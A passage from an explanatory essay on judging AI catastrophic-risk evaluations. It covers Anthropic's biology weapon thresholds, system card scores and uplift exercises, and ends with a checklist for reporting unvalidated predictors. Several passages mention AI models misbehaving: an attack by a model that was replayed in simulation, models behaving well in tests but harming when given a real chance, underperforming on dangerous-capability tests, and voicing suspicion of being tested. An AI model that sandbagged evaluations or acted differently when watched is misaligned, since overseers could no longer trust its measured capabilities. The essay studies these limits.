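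AI researchers have an advantage over psychiatrists because they can hold a model back and keep testing copies of it. AISI's simulated replays of the Mythos 5 attack showed how often the model would attack again in similar conditions. Such tests can show that an alarm was justified, but they are less able to show that it was false, because a model may behave well in simulations and still do harm when it has a real opportunity.

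Prevention also distorts what decision-makers learn. In hospitals the visible mistakes are misses, and Silva describes staff becoming steadily more averse to risk. With Fable, users complained publicly about false alarms, while a missed attempt to build a weapon might never come to light, so most of the feedback favored loosening the safeguards. Before Anthropic loosened them, it tested whether the revised classifier still caught harmful content, but such a test covers only the kinds of harmful request that someone thought to include.

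### Anthropic's biology thresholds

Anthropic also tests each new model for its ability to help make weapons, and compares the results with two thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, defines them:

- CB-1 is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage.
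- CB-2 is the ability to replace the scarce experts whose skills are now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. A well-funded team with such a model would not need to recruit one of the world's few leading specialists.

The card gives the scores that would count as notable for CB-1. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where 0.80 was notable, and 0.58 on virology questions with images, where experts averaged 0.221. It fell short on another test, which was to design DNA that would get past screening by companies that make DNA to order. It met every criterion for one of ten pathogens, and even low concern required all ten. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that a model has crossed CB-1, but treats this one as if it had. This follows from the cost rule if a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

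The CB-2 decision relied much more on people's judgement. Experts tried to plan attacks with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4. A 4 means rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could give, and no expert has yet given any model that rating. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

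In another exercise, five biologists, two of them experts in plant disease, each worked with a specialist in using language models and had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from the experts, and the company that ran the exercise with Anthropic concluded that the model had largely closed the gap in expertise. This is some evidence for CB-2, although designing a defence is only a proxy for designing a weapon. No team worked without the model, so the exercise could not measure how much of the result was due to the model.

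Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2 because it had few new ideas, poor strategic judgement and a tendency to make mistakes that only an expert would catch. The process resembles structured professional judgement in that it has a list of topics, expert ratings, a written explanation and an overall verdict. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, reaches the same verdict largely by comparing the model with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2.

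The November results for Mythos 5.2, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, were somewhat stronger. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In two exercises, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed CB-2.

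Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. He expects that somebody will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, making them suddenly much more capable, and doubts that these tests would reveal the change in advance.

There are good reasons for this doubt. If one skilled team in 50 would find such a method, an exercise with 16 independent teams would miss it 72% of the time. Slow progress can also escape notice, because each model may look only modestly better than the last, even though eight successive improvements of 10% more than double a score. A fixed threshold guards against this only if someone has specified which results would cross it. According to its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic has also changed the CB-2 threshold itself. The change may have been justified, but it makes verdicts from before and after it harder to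 compare.

The models may also perform below their ability in tests. Anthropic ran many of the Mythos 5.1 tests on a version without the usual safety training, and even that version occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous tasks. Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Compared with earlier Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often generated text expressing suspicion that it was being tested, according to Help Net Security.

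Anthropic judged Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 to be below CB-2 but gave both the expanded biology safeguards, which partly protects against an error in that judgment. If the judgment was wrong, the safeguards would still restrict what the public could do with the models. Mythos has looser safeguards, which would do less to stop a vetted user.

### What a report on a predictor should state

There are more than 200 tools for predicting violence, and *Selecting a risk assessment tool to use in practice* (Fazel and Wolf, 2018) gives ten questions for judging them. The most important question is whether anyone has validated the tool. Fazel and Wolf advise against routine use of an unvalidated tool, except in unusual circumstances where there is no suitable alternative and validation is under way. A predictor of AI catastrophe has no validated alternative, but it does not meet the second condition because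 no one is validating it.

Outside review can partly make up for the lack of validation. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument that models up to Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk through automating research. METR saw non-public material and judged that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Anyone who publishes a result from an unvalidated predictor should state:

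1. The outcome, the unit and the period that the prediction covers.
2. The range of base rates they consider plausible, and the reference class or argument behind each end of it.
3. The false positive rate, and what kind of harmless cases they measured it on.
4. What they used in place of true cases to estimate sensitivity, or that they have no estimate.
5. The chance of danger after a flag and after a pass, at both ends of the range of base rates.
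6. Which results would have changed the conclusion, written down before the test.
7. How many independent trials or raters there were, and how far the raters disagreed.
8. What response each result leads to, what it costs and who pays.
9. How they will look for false alarms and misses once they have acted.
10. Who outside the organization checked the work, what they had access to and whether they agreed.
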